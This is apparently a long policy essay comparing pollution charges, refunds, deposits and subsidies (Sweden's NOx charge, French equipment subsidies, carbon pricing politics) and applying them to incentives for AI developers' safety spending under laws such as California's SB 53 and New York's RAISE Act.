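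A refund can be hard to withdraw later. In *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, the environmental agency Naturvårdsverket proposed returning only 60% of the revenue, because the full refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions and subsidizes combustion. The agency judged that support for switching directly to a tax was low. *Särskilt yttrande av experten Erik Thornström*, a dissent on the energy industry association's website, denies that a government inquiry had shown a tax to be more effective or efficient than the refunded charge. Power and heating plants receive more from the scheme than any other industry.

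### France's subsidies for equipment

France also returned the revenue from an air-pollution charge to industry, but mostly as subsidies for pollution-control equipment. In the 1990s, the charge on nitrogen oxides was €23 to €38 per ton, about 1% of Sweden's. The subsidies covered 15% to 35% of the equipment's cost.

Millock and Nauges, in *Ex Post Evaluation of an Earmarked Tax on Air Pollution*, studied 226 steel, coke and chemical plants from 1990 to 1998. They estimated that the charge reduced emissions but that the subsidies increased them by more. They think this happened because cheaper pollution control let plants burn more fuel, and because much of the equipment wasn't very effective.

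This estimate is too large to believe. It implies that a subsidy raised a steel plant's nitrogen oxide emissions by 4,566 tons, but the subsidized plants in the three industries emitted an average of only 868 tons each. Millock and Nauges also predicted which plants would buy equipment partly from the pollution tax they paid. Plants that pollute more pay more tax, so the method could link subsidies to high emissions even if the subsidies had no effect.

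French plants got their subsidy for buying equipment, and nobody checked afterwards how well the equipment worked. Swedish plants, by contrast, had to measure their emissions continuously and gained money only by lowering them. About a third of the early Swedish reductions came from adjusting the combustion process at little or no cost, according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner. A subsidy for equipment would not have rewarded those adjustments.

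### Deposits

With a deposit, the government collects the charge first and returns it once the developer proves it acted safely. In the earlier example of a $50 million safety test, a developer could deposit $60 million before releasing a model and get it back after running the test. Its incentives would be the same as under the $60 million charge, so it would run the test. A smaller developer that couldn't earn enough to cover the test would stay out of the business. The deposit ends with a payment to the developer, but it doesn't attract new firms as a subsidy would.

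Deposits also shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer, which loses its money unless it shows that it ran the test. Sweden's charge works similarly. A plant that doesn't meet the measurement rules has to report a calculated figure higher than its measured emissions. Naturvårdsverket found that 19 plants had not met all the rules in 2024.

The government already holds the deposit, so a developer can't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt. A deposit also affects developers that never claimed a tax credit, unlike a rule that takes back credits after an accident. Its main cost is that it ties up money. At 8% interest, a $60 million deposit costs the developer $4.8 million a year, though this also gives the developer a reason to finish the test quickly.

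Deposits work best for a task with a clear end, such as a test before release. If the danger might appear years later, the government has to keep some of the money that long or give up its financial leverage over the developer.

### A version for AI

A government could charge AI developers a fee on large training runs and use the revenue to fund credits for audited safety work. This resembles Fullerton and Mohr's two-part instrument, with training runs in place of the product and safety work as the cleaner method. Suppose the fee is 10% of the cost of the runs and the credit covers half of audited safety spending. The table shows the result, in millions of dollars, for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on large training runs.

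| Safety spending | Fee | Credit | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 25 | −75 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 250 | 100 | 125 | +25 |

The benchmark is therefore safety spending equal to 20% of training costs. A new developer with low safety spending would have to pay, so the scheme wouldn't attract careless entrants.

The government sets this benchmark when it chooses the two rates. If it sets the benchmark too low, it will pay out more than it collects, as France did with its car rebates. Sweden avoids this by dividing up only the money it collects, but that method would work badly for AI. The method needs a common measure of output, and AI has no good equivalent of a megawatt-hour. Refunds based on the number of tokens sold, for example, would reward developers for selling more.

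Frontier AI also has too few developers for a Swedish-style refund. A developer that produces a share *s* of the industry's output gets back that share of whatever it pays, so a charge of *t* gives it an incentive of *t*(1 − *s*). No owner in the Swedish scheme has produced more than 12% of the energy, so every owner's incentive has been at least 88% of the charge. An AI developer with 40% of the industry's output would have an incentive of only 60% of the charge.

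A small group could also collude. Suppose auditors can score risk, and five equal developers each pay $100 million per point of risk and get back an equal share of the revenue as a refund. A precaution that removes one point costs $60 million. A developer that takes it alone saves $100 million in charges, spends $60 million, and loses $20 million in refunds, so it comes out $20 million ahead. But if all five take it, each loses as much in refunds as it saves in charges and is $60 million worse off. All five would therefore prefer an agreement not to take the precaution. Any of them could gain by breaking the agreement, but the other four would probably notice.

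The refund would also discourage developers from sharing safety techniques, a problem that Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner identify for pollution. A developer that gave the precaution to its four rivals would lose $80 million in refunds as their risk fell. A fixed benchmark avoids both problems because what a developer pays or receives does not depend on its rivals. It is therefore the better choice for AI, although developers could still lobby together for a lenient benchmark.

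If developers are going to cooperate anyway, the government could make them jointly responsible for the result. Norway exempts companies from its tax on nitrogen oxides if they join an agreement that limits their combined emissions. The limit fell from an average of about 101,000 tons a year in 2018 and 2019 to 80,500 in 2026 and 2027, according to Finansdepartementet's *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026), a finance ministry paper on whether to abolish the tax. A similar agreement for AI would need a way to add up risk across developers, which is even harder than scoring a single developer's risk.

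If nobody can score safety at all, the credit has to reward spending, as the French subsidies did. A developer that spent $50 million on safety could relabel another $150 million of ordinary work as safety work and get its whole fee back. If every developer did this, the fee would raise no money and large training runs would cost no more than before. To prevent this, the government could limit the credit to 60% of the fee, the share the Swedish agency proposed to refund. Each developer would then pay at least $40 million, however much it relabeled.

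The government could also pay only for things an inspector can verify, such as a completed outside test or a working system for monitoring AI agents. If inspectors can't verify even those, the government would do better to keep the fee and drop the credit. The fee alone would not reward care, but it would still discourage large training runs.

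## Why governments pay more often than they charge

A fee with no credit attached is the simplest of these schemes to run and probably the hardest to pass. Climate policy is the longest record of legislatures choosing between charging and paying. *Sticks vs Carrots* (Behmer, 2023) cites a 2017 poll in which 60% of expert economists called carbon taxes more efficient than clean-energy subsidies, while 18% said the reverse. Governments have nevertheless charged little for carbon and spent heavily on alternatives.

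### The record

Governments have 87 direct carbon prices in force, according to the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026). These are either carbon taxes or emissions trading schemes, in which companies need a permit for each ton they emit and can buy and sell the permits. Together these policies cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 per ton.

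Governments collect much less than $21 for each ton covered. Carbon prices raised $107 billion in 2025, or about $7 per covered ton. The world emits somewhat more than 50 billion tons a year, so the revenue came to about $2 for every ton emitted. Much of the gap between $7 and $21 comes from permits that governments give companies for free.

Payments are larger than charges. Governments allocated about $1.3 trillion to clean-energy investment between 2020 and mid-2023, according to the International Energy Agency, more than three times what carbon prices raised in those years. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) notes that early estimates put the clean-energy support in a single US law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, at about $370 billion. The estimates covered ten years, so that is about $37 billion a year. All the world's carbon taxes raised $27 billion in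 2025, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Charges are still spreading. The average carbon price has doubled in a decade, and Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* lists new schemes in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam. European drivers have long paid fuel taxes worth far more than $21 per ton of carbon, although governments introduced those taxes mainly to raise money. But governments tend to avoid new charges that are high enough to change behavior and that voters can see are meant to do so.

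The United States has avoided a national carbon price for decades. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a national emissions trading bill that would have given most of the permits away at first, but the Senate never voted on it. President Obama's Environmental Protection Agency then tried to act without Congress by setting limits for power plants that states could meet through trading. The Supreme Court struck down those limits in *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022. Voters in Washington State, which leans Democratic, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018.

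Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act less than two months later. Most of its climate support came as tax credits, including those for wind farms and electric cars. The Senate used a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. It could have used the same procedure for a carbon tax, so Senate rules don't explain why Congress chose tax credits instead. The law did contain one charge on greenhouse gases, a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities.

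### Few losers or many

The preference for payments may be partly sensible, since De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that payments suit cases where a government doesn't know what to demand from whom. But carbon emissions are fairly easy to measure, and the usual explanation for the shortage of carbon taxes is political.

A charge takes money from a small group and gives it to everyone, as Galle points out, while a payment does the opposite. Suppose a charge would cost five companies $100 million each. Each would be willing to spend $10 million on lobbyists to stop it. The $500 million in revenue would be worth about $3 to each of 150 million taxpayers, which is too little to make them lobby for the charge. If the government instead pays the five companies $500 million, the same taxpayers lose about $3 each and the companies lobby for the policy. Driesen and Popp see this pattern in existing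 carbon prices, where opposition from fossil fuel companies has led to exemptions, narrow coverage and low rates.

This explanation fits the failure of carbon taxes better than the passage of the Inflation Reduction Act. Congress paid for the act partly by imposing a minimum tax on very large corporations and forcing down the prices the government pays for some drugs. Those costs also fell on a few well-organized companies, which lobbied against them and lost. It may have helped that these were not the companies whose behavior the law was meant to change, so the coal, oil and gas industries had less to oppose.

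A payment can also be much larger per ton than a tax, because it applies to far fewer tons. Legal Planet's *Are carbon taxes a thing of the past?* argues that getting companies to invest in an expensive new technology may take an incentive of hundreds of dollars per ton. The United States emits roughly 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, so a carbon tax of $200 per ton would cost Americans about $1 trillion annually, at least until they cut their emissions. A subsidy of $200 per ton for a new technology that prevents 10 million tons would cost $2 billion. Both give the technology's developer the same incentive, but only the subsidy has any chance of passing at that rate.

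People also react differently to payments and charges. In an article on Galle's work, the Tax Policy Center suggests that politicians like payments because voters can easily connect a tax break to a new factory. A politician who instead taxed the factory's dirtier competitors would have more trouble claiming credit for the factory. The article adds that people fear losses more than they value equal gains, so a charge feels worse than an equal payment feels good.

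### What voters object to

The largest survey on the question suggests that voters' dislike of climate policy does not come from doubt that climate change is serious, so the choice between charges and payments may affect their support. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40,680 people online in 20 countries that produce 72% of the world's carbon dioxide. In nearly every country, at least three-quarters agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their country should fight it. But neither how worried people were about climate change nor how much they knew about its causes predicted which policies they supported.

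Three beliefs did predict support for a policy:

- that it would actually reduce emissions
- that it would not hurt poor households
- that it would not hurt the respondent's own household

Many people think a carbon tax does badly on all three. To them it looks like a way for rich people to pay to keep polluting, and it isn't obvious why a higher fuel price would help the climate. Public investment in clean energy does better because people can see what the money buys. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found relatively strong support for such investment when the money came from public debt or from taxes that fall mainly on the rich, and for carbon taxes whose revenue went to the poorest households. In some settings people preferred rules, such as a ban on polluting cars in city centers, to taxes.

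Voters' preference for payments over charges therefore depends partly on who pays in the end. Pollsters who ask about a subsidy without mentioning its cost will overestimate its support.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested whether explanations change people's views by showing videos to randomly chosen respondents. One video described how climate change would affect the viewer's country. It made people more willing to donate money and sign a petition, but barely changed their views on policy. The other explained three policies, including a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public in cash. It covered how each policy would work and who would gain and lose, and it increased support for all three.

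Experience with real rebates is less encouraging. Canada and Switzerland have both returned carbon revenue to the public. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that people in both countries underestimated how much they received. Telling them the correct amount hardly affected support in Switzerland and lowered it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. The Canadian charge had by then become a party issue. When a government introduces a charge, its opponents also explain it to the public, and people may judge a policy they associate with a party very differently from one that a neutral video has just explained to them.

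People also disagree about how to use the money. Across the 20 countries, respondents preferred giving revenue to the poorest people over giving everyone the same amount. But a German study cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that people there most wanted to spend the revenue on green investment and ranked payments to the poorest last. Many governments' spending is closer to the German preference. Governments earmarked more than half of the world's carbon revenue in 2024 for environmental, infrastructure and development projects, according to the World Bank's *Global Carbon Pricing Mobilizes Over $100 Billion for Public Budgets* (2025). Spending of this kind makes a charge easier to defend because the government can show what the revenue paid for.

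Dechezleprêtre and colleagues dropped a quarter of the people who started the survey for rushing or failing an attention check, though including them did not change the results. In poorer countries, the respondents were more urban and better educated than the population, which may exaggerate support there. People who expressed more support for climate policies were also more likely to sign the petition and donate, so their answers had some connection to what they did, although signing a petition is much easier than accepting a higher fuel bill every month.

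### Rules that keep newcomers out

In 1975, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. Their explanation starts from companies' profits instead of voters' opinions. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, they argued that the people whose production or consumption a government regulates prefer direct limits and have the means to get them.

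The earlier numerical example shows why companies would. In it, 10 firms each made 10 units, sold them for $20 apiece and broke even. Suppose the government limits each firm to 7 units and bans new firms. Total output falls to 70 and the price rises to $27.50. Each firm now sells $192.50 worth of output that costs $149 to make. The table compares this limit with the tax and the payment from that example, both set at $7.50 per unit.

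| Policy | Total harm | Price | Profit per firm | Government budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, before any firm leaves | 83.3 | $24.17 | −$30.60 | +$625 |
| Limit of 7 units, no new firms | 70 | $27.50 | +$43.50 | 0 |
| Payment, no new firms | 83.3 | $24.17 | +$44.40 | −$125 |
| Payment, after new firms enter | 110 | $17.50 | 0 | −$825 |

The limit makes the firms act like a cartel that the government enforces. They earn almost as much as they would from the payment, but the money comes from their customers instead of the government. If new firms can also claim the payment, existing firms eventually make no profit. Existing firms should therefore care more about whether the government keeps newcomers out than about whether it pays them.

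Buchanan and Tullock explain why companies resist taxes, but not why governments choose subsidies. If their argument is right, we should expect limits, or payments reserved for existing firms. Free permits fit the argument well, since a company that receives them keeps part of the gain from higher prices. Coal and oil fit it less well. When customers can switch to cleaner energy, a limit on dirty energy also raises rivals' profits, and a coal company may see the limit as the start of its decline.

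Buchanan and Tullock applied the same reasoning to consumers and claimed that, of two people who respond differently to prices, one would prefer equal quotas to a tax and the other would not. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, showed that the analysis behind this claim was wrong, though the error doesn't affect the argument about firms. Yohe objected more broadly that economists' preference for taxes is not fully justified when a policy's costs and benefits are uncertain. For example, if a little too much pollution would be disastrous, a fixed limit is safer than a tax whose effect nobody can predict. A government might therefore have good reasons to choose limits, regardless of what polluters want.

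### Courts and competing states

Galle adds that American courts unintentionally push lawmakers toward payments through three legal doctrines. The first is standing, which determines who may sue. A company that has to pay a charge can nearly always challenge it, because it has lost money. A taxpayer who objects to a subsidy usually can't, because courts consider the loss too widely shared.

Another reason is the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits the government's power to make people give up a right in return for a benefit. Courts have been more tolerant of paying than of punishing. For example, the government can fund a campaign against smoking without funding one in favor of it, but it can't fine people for praising cigarettes.

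The last is the dormant Commerce Clause, which stops states from discriminating against businesses in other states. A state can't tax outside companies more heavily than local ones, but it can usually give local companies cash. Combining a tax with such a subsidy is risky. Massachusetts once taxed all milk sold in the state and gave the revenue to its own dairy farmers, and the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1994.

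Courts have made charges harder to impose at the federal level too. *West Virginia v. EPA* limited what agencies can do on major questions without clear instructions from Congress. Driesen and Popp think subsidies are safer in court, because the government delivers them mainly through tax returns and grants and doesn't order anyone to change. A lawsuit might alter part of a subsidy program but would be unlikely to defeat all of it.

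Galle also argues that local governments face more pressure to pay than national ones, which is a reason to leave such policies to the national government. This is probably because companies can move, so a city that charges a factory may lose it to one that pays. For example, according to the Tax Policy Center, California gave the solar company Solyndra a $25 million tax break, in addition to $537 million in federal loan guarantees, before the company failed.

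The American record on carbon doesn't support this part of Galle's argument. California and a group of northeastern states charge for carbon through emissions trading, but the federal government never has. Voters in those states are more concerned about the climate than the average American, and that concern evidently mattered more than the risk of losing companies. In addition, the northeastern scheme covers only power plants, which can't easily move away from their customers.

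### Whether payments last longer

Supporters of payments often say that payments are harder to repeal because the companies that receive them will defend them. On the day of the 2024 US election, Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (2024) predicted that the Inflation Reduction Act's credits would outlast President Biden's climate regulations. Much of the investment the credits supported was going to Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had warned the Speaker in a letter not to repeal them. The article called full repeal increasingly unlikely, even if Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

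Republicans won all three, and in July 2025 they passed a law that ended many of the credits early. All but two House Republicans voted for it. The credit for buying an electric car ended that September, and the credit for home solar panels ended in December. To qualify, new wind and solar farms had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries mostly survived. The prediction was wrong about wind, solar and cars, but Legal Planet was right that Congress would not cut everything.

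Two well-known carbon charges were also short-lived. Australia began charging large emitters A$23 per ton in July 2012. The opposition promised to abolish the charge, won the next election and abolished it in 2014. Canada introduced a federal charge on fuel in 2019 and returned about 90% of the revenue to residents, mostly as regular payments to households. Prime Minister Mark Carney, whose own party had introduced the charge, set the rate to zero from April 2025, shortly before an election in which the Conservatives had planned to campaign against it.

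| Policy | In force | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | 2012 to 2014 | Household tax cuts and two clean-energy funding agencies |
| Canada's fuel charge | 2019 to 2025 | A separate carbon price for large industrial emitters |
| US electric car credit, in its 2022 form | 2023 to 2025 | Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries |
| US methane fee | Never collected | The fee itself, postponed to 2034 |

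The Australian case is the best evidence that payments last longer, because nearly everything the carbon price was meant to finance outlasted it. The package that introduced the price also included tax cuts to compensate households, an agency that funds renewable energy and a public bank that lends to clean-energy projects. The new government kept the tax cuts but tried to abolish the bank, and it couldn't get the bill through the Senate. It replaced the carbon price with a fund that paid companies and landowners to reduce emissions.

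The American case also allows a fairly direct comparison, because Congress created the methane fee and the tax credits in the same law and reconsidered both in 2025. Congress postponed the fee by a decade before any company had paid it, but many of the credits had already been available for more than two years.

In Canada, the charge's visibility seems to have mattered more than the fact that it was a charge. Drivers saw the fuel charge whenever they filled their tanks, while the rebate arrived in their bank accounts every three months. The industrial carbon price, which few voters see, stayed in place. Global revenue followed a similar pattern. Carbon tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because of Canada, while emissions trading revenue rose by 13%, according to H2 Bulletin. Emissions permits are usually bought by companies rather than drivers.

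These cases are well known because the charges ended, so they are weak evidence of how long charges usually last. Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991, and the European Union has had emissions trading since 2005. Payments can be unstable too. Driesen and Popp note that earlier US credits for renewable energy were often small and vulnerable to changes in policy, and Congress repeatedly let the wind credit expire before renewing it. The record supports a modest advantage for payments, mainly over charges that ordinary voters see.

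Payments might also prepare the way for charges by creating companies that profit from stricter policy. Jonas Meckling and colleagues summed this up in 2015 as "carrots buy sticks". According to Driesen and Popp, Meckling's group found that 35 of the 54 jurisdictions with a carbon price in 2013 had first adopted a policy to promote green industry. This suggests that payments can lead to charges, but some of those policies were requirements to use renewable energy rather than payments. The figure also leaves out jurisdictions that paid and never charged. The strategy may disappoint if charges don't follow. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2026) found that a United States that began with payments would later need charges about as large as if it had begun with charges.

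### Investments that a successor can't undo

A subsidy can keep having an effect after it is repealed if it paid for something that lasts. Repealing a credit for solar power leaves the existing solar farms standing, and they cost almost nothing to run, but repealing a carbon tax removes its whole effect on how much coal and gas people burn from then on. Behmer modeled this difference and found that a party that expects to lose power should subsidize clean investment even if it can set a carbon tax at any level.

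Suppose a solar plant costs $115 million to build and lasts for two terms of government. In each term it replaces gas power that would cost $40 million to produce and do $20 million of harm. With a carbon tax equal to the harm, gas power sells for $60 million per term. The solar plant can sell its power at the same price, so it earns $120 million over the two terms and investors build it.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the next government will abolish the tax. If it does, the plant will earn only $40 million in the second term. The plant's expected earnings over both terms therefore fall to $110 million, and nobody builds it. The current government still wants it built, because it would prevent $20 million of harm in the second term with or without the tax. A subsidy of slightly more than $5 million would get it built. The government could instead raise the current tax until the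 plant was profitable, but customers would then pay more for power today than it costs to produce, even counting the harm.

If both parties agreed about the harm, the next government would keep the carbon tax and the subsidy would be unnecessary. If they disagree and the greener party uses only a carbon tax, clean investment would be 34% lower than that party wants. Behmer estimates that the best subsidy is between 5% and 17% of the cost of the investment. The basic credit in the Inflation Reduction Act was 6%, but it rose to 30% for projects that met conditions on wages and training, and higher still for some others.

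In Behmer's model, the less green party also subsidizes clean energy, at about 60% of the other party's rate. Investors who expect a generous subsidy after the next election would rather wait for it, so the party in power has to offer something to keep them building. This prediction is odd given what Congress did in 2025, and it depends on the assumption that the less green party thinks emissions do somewhat less harm but still wants to reduce them.

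The model explains why a government would add a subsidy to a carbon tax, not why it would leave out the tax, as Congress did. Behmer also assumes that a successor can't stop a project once investors have paid for it. In August 2025, the Trump administration ordered work to stop on an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, and the developer needed a court order to resume. Investors who have seen this will ask for a larger subsidy.

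Behmer treats the chance of losing an election as fixed, but subsidies can change it. *Climate Policies, Investments and the Role of Elections* (2025) also finds that a government can use green subsidies to constrain its successor, and adds that the resulting investment can improve the government's own chances of reelection. Voters in a town with a new battery factory have a reason to choose the party that supports batteries, though the 2024 election shows that this reason may not be decisive.

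### How each instrument spreads between countries

Governments also watch what other countries do. If one country charges its steel companies for carbon, another country can win those companies' customers by not charging its own. If the first country subsidizes its steel companies instead, other countries may have to offer subsidies too to keep up. Driesen and Popp conclude that charges tempt countries to free-ride on others' efforts, while subsidies can start a "race to the top".

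The reaction to the Inflation Reduction Act supports them. Within months, Canada announced its own subsidies, explicitly to keep its companies competitive. The European Union relaxed its limits on subsidies so that member states could match what companies had been offered elsewhere. Subsidies for producers prompt such responses more than subsidies for consumers do, because consumers can usually spend the money on imports.

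In a subsidy race like this, countries can end up paying companies to choose one location over another, which does nothing for the climate. Driesen and Popp warn that rules favoring domestic goods can make clean technology more expensive, and poorer countries may not be able to afford to compete. Countries can also start cutting their subsidies in response to each other, since Canada and Europe have less to match now that Congress has cut the American credits.

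Charges have done better abroad than Driesen and Popp expected. They wrote that about 23% of world emissions had a carbon price in 2024 and called that limited success, but by 2026 the World Bank put the share at just over 29%. One reason may be the European Union's charge on the carbon in certain imports, which they describe. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If a steel exporter would otherwise face a charge of €80 per ton of carbon at the European border, and its own government charges €30, Europe collects only €50. The exporter pays €80 either way, so a government that refuses to charge saves the exporter no money and gives up €30 per ton to Europe.

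## What can be enacted for AI, and whether that should decide

Governments already pay AI companies far more than they charge them, but almost none of the money they pay depends on safety. Most of the charges do concern safety.

### What governments pay for

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia received $75 billion in US federal tax breaks in 2025. The total covers all their business, including online shopping and advertising, so only part of it supports AI.

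Federal law lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research, and the full price of chips and other equipment, in the year they spend the money. The same terms apply whether a developer spends the money on making its models more capable or on making them safer. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. For now, they gain from these deductions mainly when profitable companies that rent computing power to them pass on some of their tax savings.

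States compete for data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, exempting $10 billion worth of chips saves the buyer $600 million. Virginia's exemption cost the state more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025. Such an exemption discounts computing power without any safety condition. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a discount like this makes developers less safe if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

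Governments also fund safety research, but on a much smaller scale and mostly at universities and nonprofits. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. New York has launched an AI research center at a public university with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, but only if lawmakers fund it. This research may produce methods that every developer could use, but it gives developers no new reason to use them.

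Governments could use purchasing to reward safer developers, as Arbel proposes, but they can also use it to punish cautious ones. In early 2026, the US Defense Department tried to cut Anthropic out of military work after the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

### What governments charge

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that let them fine frontier developers over safety. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The table shows how long the company needed to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under each law.

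| Law | In force | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 40 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 40 minutes, then 2 hours |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation | 40 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

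DLA Piper (2026) compares the state penalties and notes that Illinois follows New York's approach. The New York figures come from *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), which also states that the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

The state penalties apply when a developer fails to publish required documents, makes false statements, fails to report incidents, or departs from its own safety framework. The California bill sets no particular standard for these frameworks, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises ten safety tests and runs nine could owe $1 million, while one that promises none and runs none might owe nothing.

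Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, the state also charges each large frontier developer a proportional share of what it spends administering the law. This may be the closest thing in American law to a tax on frontier developers, but a developer can't lower its share by being more careful.

Opposition weakened these laws before they took effect. California's lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue at which the strictest rules apply from $100 million to $500 million. New York made a similar cut to its maximum penalty, which was $10 million in the version of its law in *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026).

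Later laws have been stricter in other ways. Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's lawmakers are considering a second RAISE Act, which would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power developers use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

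### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several AI taxes, but none had passed by early December 2026. Senator Sanders introduced the stock tax in June. In August, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs proposed taxing large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly followed in September with taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits. Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had any co-sponsors at the time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

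These taxes would be much larger than the state penalties, but their main purpose is to share AI's profits and help workers who lose their jobs. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year under the House bill, which is 300 times California's maximum penalty for a violation. It would owe the same if it doubled its spending on safety. Ramzanali's list of 34 possible taxes includes taxes on data centers, chips, data and automation, but none on the risk of an accident.

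No bill to create a tax credit for AI safety research appears to have reached Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted its proposed credit in the budget package that Congress passed in July 2025. The package made deductions for research and equipment of every kind more generous but did not include the safety credit. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have since proposed a different credit, worth up to $2,500 per employee each year, for companies that train their workers to use AI.

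Proposals for binding rules have made more progress. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A Republican and a Democrat in the House have introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

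### How AI politics differs from climate politics

The AI industry has spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate state rules on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By comparison, opponents of Washington State's carbon fee, mainly oil companies, spent just over $30 million to defeat it in 2018.

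But the industry is divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A developer that already takes precautions may gain from a law that forces its rivals to take them too. Coal companies had no similar reason to support a carbon tax, because none of them could burn coal without emitting carbon.

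Opponents of charges can point to the race with China, an argument that sounds more urgent for AI than it did for climate policy. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that tools for making developers bear their own risks are largely unavailable because people think they would hold back only American companies. That objection applies less to laws like New York's, which cover any large developer that operates a frontier model in the state, wherever it is based, though not a foreign developer without American customers. The argument is also weaker against existing charges than against larger ones, since a company that can earn the maximum fine in two hours won't lose a race by paying it.

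Voters seem more willing to charge AI companies than to pay more for fuel. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Ramzanali cites another poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Support might fall once opponents campaigned against a specific tax, as happened with carbon taxes. But most voters would hardly notice the cost, since a 3% tax passed on in full would add 60 cents to a $20 monthly subscription.

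The same distrust could make payments unpopular. A senator who proposed paying a safety credit in cash, so that developers that owe no income tax also benefit, would have to explain why taxpayers should give money to companies most voters don't trust.

### Why the fines came first

The history of climate policy suggests that governments will pay companies before they charge them. Governments have followed this pattern with AI companies' business as a whole, but not with their safety work. Three states enacted fines related to safety before Congress began to consider a credit for it.

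One reason is that fines cost a government almost nothing. A 25% credit on $1 billion of safety spending would cost $250 million a year, and few states would want to spend that much on research that benefits the whole world. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also look like rules rather than taxes. They charge nothing for building a risky model as long as the developer publishes its plans, follows them and reports what goes wrong.

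Galle described a pressure on local governments to pay companies, which depends on whether companies can escape charges by moving. A developer can't avoid New York's RAISE Act by leaving the state, because the act covers any large frontier model it deploys there, so it would have to give up its New York customers. Data centers can move easily, which may explain why both New York and Illinois have offered them tax exemptions while passing laws to fine frontier developers.

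The fines may have passed partly because they are so small. The EU's much higher maximum fine shows that a legislature can enact a large penalty for AI, but Europe has few frontier developers of its own to oppose one. No American state has yet tested whether a fine large enough to change a developer's plans could pass.

### The case for paying now

Arbel argued in AI Frontiers in April 2026 that tax credits and similar rewards suit a period when the federal government is hostile to regulation. A senator can support them as an investment in American leadership, without defending restrictions on American companies. He also argued that they "foreclose nothing", since a government can add stricter measures later.

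Events have weakened the first claim. Illinois passed its law less than three months after Arbel's article appeared, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had been asking for a tax credit, proposed binding federal rules for a handful of well-resourced developers 17 months later in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Congress still has not passed such rules, though, and it might find a credit easier to pass.

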